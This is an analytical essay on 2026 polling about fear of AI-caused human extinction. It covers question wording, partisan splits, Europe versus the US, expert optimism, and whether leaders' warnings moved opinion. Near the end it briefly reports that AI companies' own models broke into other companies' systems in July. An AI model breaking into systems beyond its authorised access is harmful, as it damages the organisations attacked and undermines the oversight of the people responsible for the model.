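Questions about extinction vary even more than questions about AI in general. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of registered voters taken before the September warnings. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll that the firm Public First ran for Politico the week after Coxon resigned.

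| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | There is a high risk of extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

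The two highest figures come from the least demanding questions. Without the people who told Politico's pollsters that the risk was only moderate, that poll's figure falls to 37%, close to the 33% in the ABC poll. "Concerned" is particularly vague. Of two people who think extinction has a 1% chance, one may say she is very concerned because it would be so terrible, and the other may say he isn't concerned because it probably won't happen.

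Roughly a third of Americans therefore say they see a serious danger of extinction, far more people than ever belonged to the futurist communities. Yudkowsky treats that danger as the most important fact about the world, but few of them do. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Another 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI that high, and they made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

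People worry more about other dangers than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, compared with 33% for extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's central argument is about the second danger, in which nobody intends harm.

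The public also seems to share futurists' fear of AI but not their hope. Futurists who fear extinction mostly believe that AI could also end disease and ageing. In the ABC poll, just 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, fewer than saw a high risk of it killing everyone. These answers are hard to reconcile, since an AI able to outwit all of humanity should also be able to help with office work. Some respondents may be expressing distrust of the industry. In Quinnipiac's survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pollsters have also mostly asked about jobs and convenience, and might find more hope if they asked about curing cancer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a September poll, reports that Americans expect medical and scientific breakthroughs from AI and that very few want to stop it completely.

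Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are "two distinct channels of opposition". The CBS poll gives some reason to doubt that they are fully separate, because people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, as the affect heuristic would predict. To settle the question, a pollster would have to publish the shares of a local data centre's opponents and supporters who expect extinction.

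An older YouGov result looks more like the futurists' pattern, with 63% of people who often used AI tools at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users were also the more hopeful group in YouGov's 2025 poll. Using AI may persuade people that it is powerful, and so raise both their hopes and their fears. This explanation is tentative because the two polls questioned different people at different times.

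### Europeans and experts

Fear of extinction is probably not the main reason Americans dislike AI, since continental Europeans would face the same risk but are less negative about it. In a survey of nearly 14,000 people by the pollster Mandate, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% across seven countries in continental Europe. An analysis of the results in Social Europe suggests that data centres and job losses have hardly reached the continent yet. In America, 63% said a data centre next door would be bad news, while the figure in the European countries was between a third and a half of that.

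Europeans were often undecided rather than enthusiastic. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. In Spain, 65% used chatbots weekly, compared with 37% in Britain. News coverage could also explain part of the difference, since people in English-speaking countries may get darker stories about AI, but nobody has compared the survey's results with what its respondents read.

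Fear of extinction from AI varies much less between countries. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 9% to 16% chose AI or robots, depending on the country, and 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. This is further evidence that the American backlash is mostly about concerns more immediate than extinction.

AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public, which weakens the idea that experts taught the public to worry. The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem* cites Stanford's AI Index report for 2026, in which 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on people's jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The same figures appeared in a Pew study published in April 2025, so the gap probably predates the backlash of 2026. In that study, 56% of experts and 17% of the public thought AI would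 be good for the United States over the next 20 years. However, the experts on television are often the most worried ones, and a viewer who has heard Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger could easily believe that the whole profession is frightened.

### Do leaders move the public?

General attitudes toward AI barely moved, even after a warning in a resignation post drew 115 million views. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and at the end of September 53% said so. Around 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% told a different pollster in October that it was developing too fast.

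Reuters/Ipsos did find a rise in the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society, from 36% in August to 39% on 20 September, the highest since the question began in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. 69% said they had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown.

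None of these questions was about extinction, and the warnings may have changed opinion on that without changing the answers to these questions. The warnings may also have made an existing worry more important to people, or given them a proposal to support. In the Politico poll, 48% of respondents wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

The public's mood changed sharply in 2023, but Pew's surveys before and after the change are eight months apart. In those months, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement were released, and millions of people talked to a chatbot for the first time. Any of these could have caused the change. In 2025 the US government told Americans that the danger was exaggerated, but they became no calmer, at least by YouGov's measure.

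Partisans may still take their cue from their own side. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Opinion on data centres divided even faster in Wisconsin. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of Democratic voters there who said the costs outweighed the benefits rose from 56% to 85%, while the share of Republicans rose from 53% to 55%. A Republican president was promoting AI and calling the warnings a hoax, which gave conservatives a reason to stay calm and liberals a reason to worry. Liberals may also have turned against AI because they disliked seeing its executives at the White House, which would have little to do with arguments about risk.

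Concern about AI crosses party lines in the United States, which makes the labels misleading. "Doomer" suggests a small sect, and Social Europe warns European progressives against a culture war in which "the left owns the fear and the right owns the future". But in the ABC poll, 54% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Both Sanders and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, have called for federal action.

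There is little sign that public mood moved the President either, since he kept to his policy even though two-thirds of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. A politician can ignore a worry that only 6% of voters rank near the top, though that is harder for local officials who have to approve a data centre. The heads of the AI companies, who don't face voters, changed their tone most. They had just seen their own models break into other companies' systems, and thousands of workers in their industry had asked for a slowdown.

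Weekly polls that repeated the same questions could help separate these explanations by showing what changed first. If leaders move the public, worry about extinction should jump within days of a leader's warning, mostly among people who heard it, while worry about electricity bills should stay where it was. If leaders are responding to the public, worry should rise before they speak, and politicians from places with disputed data centres should speak first. If both are reacting to what the machines do, public worry and leaders' warnings should rise together after a disclosure like July's. To distinguish a two-point change from chance, each poll would need about 4,500 people, more than three times as many as Reuters/Ipsos questioned in September. Reuters/Ipsos has asked its question since March, so its answers from before and after the July break-ins could already give a rough idea of whether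 opinion turned before Coxon wrote anything.
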